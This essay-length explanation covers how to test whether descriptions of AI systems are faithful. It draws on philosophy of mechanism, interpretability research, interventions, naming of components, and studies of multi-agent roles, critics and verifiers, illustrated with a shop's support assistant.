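*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from start or set-up conditions to finish or termination conditions (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For the support assistant, the process starts when the question arrives and finishes when the program sends the reply.

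The word "regular" matters because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The five-step story of the headphones describes one run. It would take more runs to show that the model usually requests the calculator instead of working out the refund itself.

A functional analysis in Cummins's sense can leave out much about the parts that have the capacities. *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (Piccinini and Craver, 2011) therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch", a mechanistic explanation that omits some of the structure. Adding the missing structure turns the sketch into a full explanation.

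Others doubt that every functional analysis is an unfinished description of a mechanism. *Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what they ought to be. According to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, the answer depends on whether tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them. If they do, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. The refund task is a good candidate because the shop's policy determines which refund is correct, whatever calculates it. But an engineer can't work out which component to repair from a description of the task alone.

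### How a system could work and how it does work

A description can be detailed and consistent but still wrong. For example, the language model could have put "€68" in the draft by copying the calculator's figure, or it could have calculated the amount itself from the 15 per cent deduction in the retrieved passage, without using that figure. Both accounts fit everything the customer saw, but at most one is a complete account of how the assistant worked on that occasion.

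The same problem arises inside neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many algorithms can perform any given task, so success at the task doesn't reveal which one a model uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts a case in which two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations had looked valid. It also cites work in which plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the model. To be faithful and not just plausible, a description has to match the process that produced the behaviour.

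Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such processes inside trained networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the field should adopt the life sciences' methods of decomposition, localisation and recomposition (rebuilding a system from what one has learned about it). They contrast this with methods such as LIME, which can show that income affected a loan decision but not how the network used it.

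Their main example comes from research published in 2020 and 2021 on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found units in one of its early layers that responded to curves, and traced their connections back to the input. Units that detected simple edges fed into detectors of lines and early curves, which fed into the curve detectors. This few-sentence description covered a circuit with about 50,000 parameters.

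The researchers then tested another explanation, that the units were detecting a set of familiar curved objects instead of curves in general. They ruled this out with artificial images, which showed that the units responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. One researcher also used the description to build a copy of the circuit, setting its connection strengths by hand. The copy and the original responded very similarly to the same images.

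Kästner and Crook regard the copy as a severe test, one that a false description would probably have failed. This is convincing when combined with the tracing of the connections, because similar responses alone would show only that the described circuit could detect curves. The example covers part of the first five layers of one classifier, which is narrower than their aim of explaining how AI systems work as a whole.

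They consider the worry that nobody understands the brain this way either, and reply that AI researchers have complete access to a network's numbers and can run any experiment they like. That is true for someone who has the model, but the shop rents its model from a supplier and can experiment only on the messages that go in and out.

#### When a sketch is enough

A shop that can't see inside its model may still be able to explain a refund. Kästner and Crook say that people can benefit from an explanation that doesn't go down to a model's individual parameters, and that fairly abstract descriptions are sometimes sufficient. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) goes further and treats descriptions of neural networks in general as mechanism sketches, because they leave out the physical hardware. This omission is usually harmless, but Rabiza makes an exception for cases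 where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model running on a smartphone.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one. The best way to divide a network depends on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They propose judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

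An assistant can usefully be described as a retriever and a model, or as a retriever, a drafter and a checker. But two descriptions can't both be true if they contradict each other, as "the model copied the figure" and "the model ignored the figure" do when they refer to the same draft. A description can leave out details that wouldn't change the answer to the question being asked. "A calculator applied the 15 per cent deduction" may be enough for the customer, but an engineer investigating a wrong deadline needs to know that the calculator never returned a date.

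### Why a feeling of understanding is poor evidence

People can overestimate how well they understand a system when they judge by reflection alone. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and rated their earlier understanding again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an "illusion of explanatory depth".

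The illusion was much stronger for explanations than for knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it. It was strongest for things whose workings people can partly see. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for knowledge they already have.

The experiments did not involve AI systems, but a diagram with labelled boxes could plausibly have the same effect, because it gives the reader visible parts and a familiar word for each. Someone who feels sure how the checker works could start by writing down what it receives, what it compares and what happens after it rejects a draft. This can reveal gaps in their understanding, but checking whether their answers are true requires evidence from the system.

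### Comparing the description with the code and traces

The most direct test is to look for each claimed part and connection in the program. In 1995 Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan published a systematic way to do this for ordinary software, in *Software Reflexion Models*. They started from the observation that engineers reason about programs with box-and-arrow sketches, which are almost always inaccurate. Their method keeps the sketch and uses the code to correct it:

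1. An engineer draws the boxes and arrows that she believes describe the program.
2. A tool extracts actual relations from the source code, such as which functions call which others.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns pieces of the code to the boxes.
4. Another tool compares the two and sorts the arrows. A *convergence* is an arrow in both the sketch and the code, a *divergence* is in the code but not in the sketch, and an *absence* is in the sketch but not in the code.
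5. The engineer investigates the differences, then corrects the sketch or the map and repeats the comparison.

An engineer applied the method to the virtual memory subsystem of NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. Within a few hours, he computed several of these models and gained a useful overview of the subsystem. Engineers also used the method in an experimental reorganisation of Microsoft Excel. Both are reports of practical experience, with no comparison group of engineers who did the same work without the method.

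The support assistant shows why the choice of relation in step 2 is important. Its controlling program makes every call, so a tool that extracted calls would find arrows from the program to each component and none between the components. Nearly every arrow in the shop's diagram would count as an absence. Data flow is a better basis for comparison. Some of the results would be:

| Arrow | In the shop's diagram? | Does data flow this way? | Result |
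|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever → Drafter | Yes | Yes, the passages | Convergence |
| Retriever → Checker | No | Yes, the passages | Divergence |
| Calculator → Checker | No | Yes, the figure | Divergence |
| Drafter → Customer | No | Yes, the approved draft | Divergence |
| Checker → Customer | Yes | No, the checker outputs only "approve" | Absence |

The diagram may still be useful. The engineer could, for instance, keep the arrow from Checker to Customer and use a different line style for permission. But readers should know about the missing arrow from Calculator to Checker, because it concerns the system's main protection against wrong amounts.

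Rabiza uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between structural transparency, which is knowing how code realises an algorithm, and run transparency, which is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. A code map gives only structural transparency. It shows which routes exist, while a trace shows which ones a run took. For an assistant whose model decides when to request the calculator, the shop needs both the map and the trace, because the decision isn't written anywhere in the code.

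Even together, the two leave out what the model did with its input. The trace shows that 68 went in and "€68" came out, but it would look the same if the model had ignored the figure and done its own arithmetic.

### Changing a part

An intervention can distinguish those two possibilities. An engineer intercepts the calculator's 68 and gives the drafting model 61 instead. If the amount promised in the draft is €61, the model is using the figure it was given. If the amount is €68, it came from somewhere else, probably the model's own arithmetic. This test relies on a view of causation that Rabiza takes from the philosopher James Woodward, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second.

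The engineer can test the checker's role by giving it the correct figure, 68, and a polite draft that promises €80. A checker that compares amounts should reject the draft, while one that checks only for politeness should approve it. She should repeat both experiments with different amounts and wordings, and also run the assistant unchanged, because a language model's output can vary by chance.

Removing a part is more drastic, and the result is harder to interpret. Without a calculator, the model might receive an error message, apologise and tell the customer to telephone. This shows how the assistant behaves in a situation it may not have been prepared for, but not what the calculator contributes in normal use. Replacing or correcting a part's output is usually less disruptive. For example, someone testing an image-captioning system might correct its list of detected objects and see whether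 the caption improves.

Replacement can put a component in unfamiliar conditions too. The figure 61 contradicts the policy passage, which implies 68, and this conflict might cause the model to recalculate when it would normally just copy. The engineer could avoid the conflict by editing the passage to say 25 per cent and replacing the calculator's figure with 60. But then copying and calculating would both give €60, so she couldn't tell from the draft which the model had done. She would learn more by trying both kinds of change than from either alone.

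A backup can completely hide a part's role. If the engineer removes the calculator and the draft still contains the promise of €68, because the model works out the amount from the passage, that doesn't show that the calculator does nothing. Cummins used kidneys to explain why. A person with two healthy kidneys could lose the left one and still have clean blood, so the left kidney isn't necessary, but its function is still to remove waste from the blood. If a part had to be necessary to have a function, scientists who knew only about the left kidney would have been wrong to attribute any function to it.

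The engineer can look for a backup by disabling the calculator and the deduction passage separately and then together. If the amount goes wrong only when both are disabled, either is enough on its own. The test doesn't show which one the model uses when both are available.

An intervention that changes the output can also mislead. Stopping the controlling program would prevent every refund message, even though the program contains no refund rule. The result shows that the assistant depends on the program, but not what the program does.

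### Asking a reader to predict new behaviour

A simple version of the test that Zhu and colleagues proposed is to give someone the description and, before running the assistant, record her predictions for cases she hasn't seen. Rabiza describes a similar test that is automated, in which one language model uses a feature's written label to predict when that feature will be active inside another model.

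Good test cases are ones the description might get wrong. Suppose the draft tells the customer that she can return the headphones until 12 April, which is ten days too late. According to the shop's description, the checker compares the answer with the policy, so a reader would probably predict a rejection. But the policy gives the limit only as "30 days", and the checker doesn't receive the order record with the delivery date, so it can't detect the error unless the draft mentions that date.

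Another useful case is an opened product 31 days after delivery. The reader can't confidently predict the result because the description omits what the calculator returns after the time limit. This gap is easier to deal with than a false statement.

Testing a description on new cases matters because people can easily fit one to cases they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two probabilities to distinguish fitting old data from predicting new data. The accuracy of an explanation *E* is P(*x_T* | *E*), where *x_T* is the data used to construct it. Its fruitfulness is P(*x_I* | *E*), where *x_I* is data that became available only afterwards. They defined these for explanations of individual networks, but the same distinction applies to a description of a whole assistant.

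They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that a small change would make them worse. They score an explanation by log P(*x_T* | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k*(*E*) is its complexity, and a hard-to-vary explanation is at a local maximum of this score. Suppose the shop responds to the wrong deadline by writing that the checker compares the answer with the policy "except for dates", and then adds another exception after each new surprise. The description would fit all the known cases, but it would grow longer without predicting the next one any better. The single statement that the checker receives no order record covers many of the same cases.

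People can predict a model's behaviour correctly without having a true description of it. Most people know how refunds work, and could predict a polite answer with a deduction without reading any description. A comparison group that sees the cases but not the description would show how much the description helps. A false description can also lead to correct predictions if the true one would predict the same results in the cases tested. Someone who believes that the model ignores the calculator will correctly predict €68 for the headphones, and every other refund where the model's own arithmetic would give the same answer as the calculator.

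Wrong predictions are also ambiguous, because the description may be false or the reader may have misunderstood a true one. Asking the reader which sentence led to each prediction helps to tell these apart.

### Comparing independent describers

Two engineers can describe the assistant independently, then compare their accounts. This takes little effort and can expose choices that a single author doesn't notice. Weber did the classification alone, without this check.

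The comparison is informative only to the extent that the engineers work independently. If both rely on the supplier's diagram, they may both repeat its mistakes. Role labels can have the same effect, since two people who see a component named "fact checker" will probably both write that it checks facts. Their descriptions can therefore agree and still be wrong. Having one engineer work from the code and the other from traces would at least give them different evidence.

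Two engineers may describe the same system differently because their purposes differ. One may count the drafter and the checker as two agents while the other counts one model, and Williams and colleagues' pluralism allows for both. But if one writes that the model copies the refund and the other that it calculates it, they disagree about how the model produces the figure. Replacing the 68 with 61 should produce different drafts under the two accounts, so they can run that experiment instead of arguing about the wording.

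## Do components do what their names say?

Programmers gave components hopeful names long before language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called such names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a later summary with the same title, explains that they describe what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does.

### The renaming test

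McDermott's main example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, and so assumes what the researcher still has to show. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's warning that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The new name doesn't change how the program runs, so any loss of conviction shows how much people were relying on the old one.

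*Truly Part of You* recounts another of McDermott's examples, a network of linked concepts in which HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS entry contained only its name. McDermott wrote that if STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the result "looks much more dubious".

The test works on current agents too. Suppose the online shop adds two steps to its support assistant and writes: "The planner works out how to handle the request, and the reflection step finds and corrects mistakes in the draft." Without the names, this becomes: "G1 receives the customer's message and outputs a numbered list, which goes to the drafter. G2 receives the draft and outputs comments, and the drafter runs again with the comments added." Anyone can confirm the second version from a trace, but that version leaves open whether the drafter follows the list and whether the comments point to real mistakes.

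An engineer can test whether G1 plans and whether G2 finds mistakes. To test G1, she could give the drafter a list that G1 wrote for a different customer. If the drafts stay the same over many such swaps, G1 isn't planning anything, however sensible its lists look. To test G2, she needs correct drafts as well as drafts with known mistakes, because a component that objects to everything would flag every mistake too.

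In McDermott's example, renaming UNDERSTAND changed nothing in the program, but the words "You are a reviewer" in a language model's prompt are part of its input. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers changed only the role label on an erroneous claim. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A label can therefore change behaviour without describing it correctly. The renaming test involves changing the name in the description of the system while leaving the prompt as it is, because changing the prompt is a separate experiment.

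Designers need descriptive names because they have to say what a component is for before it exists, and a diagram of twenty boxes labelled G1 to G20 would be almost useless. Mitchell considers a similar defence of mental words such as "read", that they are just shorthand and that IBM's scientists know their Watson system doesn't read as people do. She replies that the shorthand can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She supports this with examples rather than measurements, including an IBM executive's claim that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

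Names do little harm when someone states their scope. "Checker: compares the amount in the draft with the calculator's figure; does not check dates" keeps the convenient name and makes claims a reader can check. Tests can have wishful names too. Mitchell points out that datasets named after reading comprehension or language understanding cover very limited versions of those skills, and models can often score well on them through shortcuts. A high score on a "planning" benchmark is similarly weak evidence that G1 plans anything for the shop.

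### Named modules under inspection

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked named components one at a time. They studied neural module networks, in which a sentence becomes a small program made of named, learned modules. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

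Here `find` should select every dog in the picture, `filter` should keep the black ones, and `equal` should compare the two counts. Designers chose the names and the connections, but training determined what `find` and `filter` did. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the program accurately described how the network reached its answer.

The researchers used two datasets, NLVR2 and DROP. In NLVR2, the network has to decide whether a sentence about two images is true. An object detector proposes boxes around things in the images, and modules such as `find` give each box a probability of belonging in their output. In DROP, the network answers questions about a passage, and the modules spread probability over its words.

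For 536 examples from NLVR2, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The researchers supplied the correct program for each example so that errors in translating the sentence couldn't count against the modules. A selected box counted as right if it overlapped enough with an expert's box. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that were right with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. It runs from 0 to 1, but the highest possible score here was 0.89 because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

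The first network answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly, almost as many as the underlying model without modules (71.7 per cent). Its faithfulness score was 0.11. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` still produced the right number.

Subramanian and colleagues then tried several changes. The original `count` module, Layer-count, had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could do some of the finding itself. Sum-count could only add up the probabilities it received. Graph-count also had no access to the visual features, but used fewer than 300 adjustable numbers to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. The researchers also trained `find` and `filter` in advance on other images with known correct boxes, and in some versions they hid the words a module wasn't supposed to use.

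| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, modules trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The last version was about four times as faithful as the first but 2.5 percentage points less accurate. It still reached only about half the attainable score, and the score for one module, `relocate`, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

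A low score can have causes other than one module taking over another's job. The average score was 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which looks more like trouble recognising rare objects. Some boxes also narrowly missed the overlap threshold. When the researchers stopped penalising boxes that overlapped at all with the right ones, the first network's score rose to 0.25 and the last one's to 0.62. The size of the problem depends on the scoring method, but the last network scored higher than the first under every method they tried.

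For DROP, they marked the correct output of each module for 215 questions and measured

*I* = −Σ*ᵢ* log Σ*ₜ* *p*(*t*),

where the inner sum adds the probability that the module gave to the words *t* in the *i*th correct stretch of text. Lower is better. Training some modules on their own outputs as well as on the final answer improved this from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Extra supervision therefore cost nothing here. Removing a module did have a cost. In a version without example programs to learn from, a module called `extract-answer` could bypass all the others. Taking it out improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

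Subramanian and colleagues also removed the modules for sorting and comparing, which gave a score of 8.4, and concluded that modules with simple jobs are crucial for faithfulness. That score is worse than 6.5 but better than the 11.2 of the network with those modules and no extra supervision, so the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. They reason, sensibly, that without a module that picks the maximum, `find[touchdown]` has to locate the longest touchdown by itself.

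Faithful modules didn't always make a network better at new kinds of question. On DROP, when the training questions included maximums but no minimums, supervising the modules raised the score on minimums and similar questions from 32.3 to 78.3. But on NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on unfamiliar programs.

### Why the final answer doesn't fix the roles

Training on final answers compares only the last output with the correct one. Suppose a network has to count black dogs. In one version, `find` selects all the dogs and `filter` removes those that aren't black. In another, `find` selects only the black dogs and `filter` lets everything through. Both give the same count, so training doesn't favour either.

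The same point holds for any two modules in a row. If *f* passes its output to *g*, and *h* is any transformation that can be undone, then

(*g* ∘ *h*⁻¹) ∘ (*h* ∘ *f*) = *g* ∘ *f*.

As long as the modules are flexible enough, the first can do the extra work *h* and the second can undo or absorb it without changing the answer.

Using a module in many programs didn't remove this freedom, because the network computed its representation of each word from the whole sentence. A `find` that always selected only black dogs would fail on sentences that don't mention colour. But as Subramanian and colleagues explain, in the phrase "red car" the representation of "car" may also express "red", so `find[car]` can select only the red cars and leave `filter` with nothing to do. In one of their examples `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the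 picture was eating. Hiding the other words prevented this. The simpler `count` modules helped because they couldn't compensate for a `find` that selected the wrong objects.

An engineer who adjusts the prompts in a system of several components and checks only the final answers can't tell whether each component does the job it is named for. The answers may improve because the planner has started solving the problems instead of just planning how to solve them.

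### Concept leakage

A component can also do what its name says while passing on something else. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which have two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second uses only those predictions to produce an answer. For instance, the first part might predict "black wings" and "hooked bill" from a photograph, and the second might name the species. The design is attractive because a person can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong.

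The first part usually outputs probabilities. Suppose it gives "black wings" a probability of about 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both values indicate black wings, but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. The number labelled "black wings" then carries information about something other than wings. Training the two parts together encourages this, because any useful detail encoded in the decimals reduces the final error.

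*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that learned concept values carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious fixes don't fully remove this extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it.

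Leakage is harder to notice than a swapped role. A `find` module that selects only black dogs gives the wrong output for its name, so comparing that output with the experts' boxes reveals the fault. A leaky concept can be right about black wings every time and still pass on other information. One test for leakage is to round each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. If the final answers get much worse, the second part was relying on more than the named concepts.

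Components that exchange free text have far more opportunity to do work that their names don't describe. For example, a planner can write the complete solution into its plan, and an executor can then copy it out.

### Do agents keep to their assigned roles?

Yang and colleagues tested whether role prompts prevent this. Their teams had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, and solved up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems. In one condition, each agent had an ordinary role prompt, and the planner's prompt prohibited calculating or stating a final answer. In the other, all three agents received the same instruction to continue the work. Both conditions used the same order of agents and allowed the same number of model calls.

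The researchers counted how often all three agents stated their own final answer in the first round, which would mean the team was working as three solvers in a row. With role prompts, this happened in none of the first rounds for two of the models and in 12 per cent for the third. With a generic prompt instead, it happened in 88 to 97 per cent. The agents given roles therefore mostly kept to them, although some of the gap arose because the generic prompt asked every agent for an answer.

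An agent can also do the work without stating the answer. In another condition, the planner had to use a fixed format with no answer field, and it never gave an answer. Another model judged a sample of these rounds and still found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of them.

Keeping to the roles didn't improve the teams' first answers. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for one model, about the same for another, and 5 percentage points higher without roles for the third. A component called a planner can therefore do the planning without making the answer better.

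Swapping roles between agents is another useful test. *ExRole* (2026) extracts roles from records of how teams behaved, then assigns each role to every agent, early, midway and late in the conversation. Across 3,600 runs on questions from the MuSiQue dataset, different agents given the same role acted very similarly, and the average difference between roles was 48 to 60 times larger. This is strong evidence that behaviour followed the role and not the agent or its position. But these roles came from observed behaviour, so the result may not apply to roles a designer made up.

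Without a swap, a match between label and behaviour is little evidence that the label caused the behaviour. In *CoEvolve* (2026), three executors had personas such as "a calm and methodical thinker" and "a rigorous and independent-minded evaluator". The system often used the calm one for planning and the rigorous one for diagnosing problems, as their personas would suggest. *CoEvolve* cautions that this doesn't show that the personas caused the pattern.

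Logs sometimes name the wrong component. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 3.8 per cent of the issues it examined as role problems. Thirty of these concerned failures to assign roles correctly, and six concerned wrong labels in logs or chat histories. One user of AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, found that the chat history attributed messages from the component representing the user to the assistant. Such errors can mislead anyone who uses a trace to check a description of the system. The percentage is weak evidence of how often agents drift from their roles, because people tend to report faults that they notice.

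How much a role contributes can also vary, even when its name stays the same. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested a weaker and a stronger model in each of two roles, planner and executor. On financial questions, it attributes a gain of 34.3 percentage points to the stronger executor and a loss of 5.7 points to the stronger planner. On a programming benchmark, with openly available models, the stronger planner added 20 points and the stronger executor did not help.

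### Do critics and verifiers catch errors?

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the critic's role as quality assurance, which is meant to stop errors from spreading. For this to work, a critic has to flag wrong answers, leave right ones alone, and affect what the system does next.

Checking is common. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and check their own work, with no separate critic. For each run, language models identified the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official test to find out whether the solution was already right before the agent checked it.

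The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 per cent of cases but detected only 61 per cent of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time. That last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of every 100 solutions, about 32 were correct and 29 of those passed the check, but so did 26 of the 68 wrong ones. The statement "The agent verified its work" was therefore true of nearly every run but was weak evidence that the result was correct.

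Passing a check was poor evidence that a solution was correct, but the agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and average accuracy rose from 32 per cent for first solutions to 57 per cent for final ones.

#### The cost of false alarms

A critic can catch more errors simply by objecting more often. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model attempt 100 olympiad problems, then gave the same solutions to three different reviewers. The model had solved 52 of the problems before any review, and it could revise each rejected answer once.

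| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| A model from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| A much weaker model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Although the solver's own model caught the most errors as a reviewer, the model from the other family improved the results more. Self-review also rejected 18 correct answers, but the solver repeated its answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in only three. Adding the weak reviewer doubled the cost and made no difference to the results.

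Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability, but the reviewers also came from different model families, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. With only 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between the first two reviewers could be due to chance.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for the balance between repair and damage. If a detector flags *N* answers, a share *π* of them really wrong, then the change in the number of correct answers after a retry is

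Δ = *N*[*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*],

where *R* is the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs and *D* is the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. In the paper's test, the detector flagged 540 answers and 473 were wrong, so it was right 88 per cent of the time. The retries repaired 58 answers and spoiled 50. A good detector therefore gained only eight correct answers, because the model could seldom fix what it had got wrong.

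#### When nobody acts on the criticism

A correct objection has no effect if the next component doesn't act on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared a planner-executor-reviewer team with three equal agents that discussed a shared answer, using 4,181 mathematics problems. The specialised reviewer's warnings were correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for warnings in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the next answer only 34 per cent of the time in the team with roles, compared with 94 per cent in the discussion. The team with roles solved 85 per cent of the problems, and the discussion group solved 89 per cent.

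The two designs differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Requiring the team to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy, but putting the criticism directly into the solver's working text helped somewhat. In a description of such a system, what happens to a criticism is at least as important as which component makes it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same weakness in longer tasks. In 72 per cent of failed runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The paper places 44 runs under "incorrect verification", a category in the MAST list of multi-agent failures. The initial errors that verifiers approved in these runs included fabrications, misread observations and defective instructions.

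A reviewer may also have the power to block answers, which its name doesn't suggest. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with and without roles, the team could submit an answer to an outside evaluator only if the third agent approved. The evaluator knew the correct answer and returned a hint after each failure. With one model, the team with a "reviewer" submitted 1.27 answers per problem that it first got wrong, and eventually solved 22 per cent of those problems. The team without roles submitted 3.20 answers per problem and solved 61 per cent.

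The researchers then kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a set of 400 problems, the team recovered from 61 per cent of its failures, up from 20 per cent. This was a single run with one model, and in practice a team rarely gets unlimited hints from an evaluator that knows the answer. A strict reviewer would make more sense where each submission is expensive. Still, the reviewer's largest measured effect was to control the team's access to feedback, which the description "the reviewer checks the answer" leaves out.

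#### What makes a check more reliable

Models seem to correct their errors best when given outside information. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier that compares a model's statements with reference data. When the verifier flagged an error and supplied the correct fact, the model repaired the error 80 to 97 per cent of the time. When a different detector flagged errors without supplying a fact, only 46 per cent of the new answers were correct. The main difficulty was finding the errors. For one property of materials, even an improved verifier caught only 19 per cent of them.

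The results for programming are similar. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed a finished program "barely beat chance". Telling the coding agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

Seeing earlier versions of a piece of work can also affect a critic's judgement. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, a critic that had seen previous versions accepted seven successive versions of an incomplete solution, all of which were rejected by a critic that hadn't. The critics mostly helped, but on one problem a critic accepted a proof that human referees rejected, and on another a critic kept rejecting a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

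Some critics do well in narrower work. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports a critic that caught 87 per cent of real issues across 500 cases. About one in eight of its objections was unfounded, and revisions fixed 91 per cent of the issues it flagged. These figures are much better than those for mathematics or programming, and they at least include false alarms.

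Many accounts of a critic's success can't include the proportion of errors it caught or its rate of false alarms. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with several layers of critics, in which errors reached the user in 7.9 per cent of 522 sessions. That is a share of sessions, not errors, so it doesn't show what proportion of errors the critics caught. The paper gives no rate of false alarms because nobody had recorded whether the code was correct before the critics asked for changes.

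## Can the behaviour of the whole be predicted from descriptions of the parts?

Suppose the online shop has tested its support assistant, knows that each component does roughly the job it is named for, and has money to improve one of them. The best choice depends on how errors travel through the system. The shop's diagram suggests improving the retriever, because everything later depends on the passages it returns, but a list of parts and roles contains little information about how errors travel. One way to find out is to correct each part's output by hand and rerun the rest of the system.

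### Correcting a captioning system part by part

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a program that wrote captions for photographs. It had three learned components:

1. A visual detector listed words that might apply to the photograph, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned those words into 500 likely sentences. It had no access to the photograph.
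3. A reranker compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

The researchers paid people online to rate the captions for 1,000 photographs and to correct the components' outputs, which simulated much better components without anyone having to build them. The workers added and removed words in the detector's output, marked sentences from the language model that were badly written or described something implausible, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers deleted the marked sentences, fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining steps and asked people to rate the new captions.

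| Parts corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers knew its parts best, but they wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The top ten captions often included a better one than the system chose, and the workers' votes changed the choice for 76.9 per cent of the photographs. Correcting the language model achieved little because most captions with bad language had other faults too.

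### The blender and the teddy bear

One photograph of a cake received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement. Each component contributed to the error and any of them might have prevented it, so the error can't reasonably be blamed on one of them.

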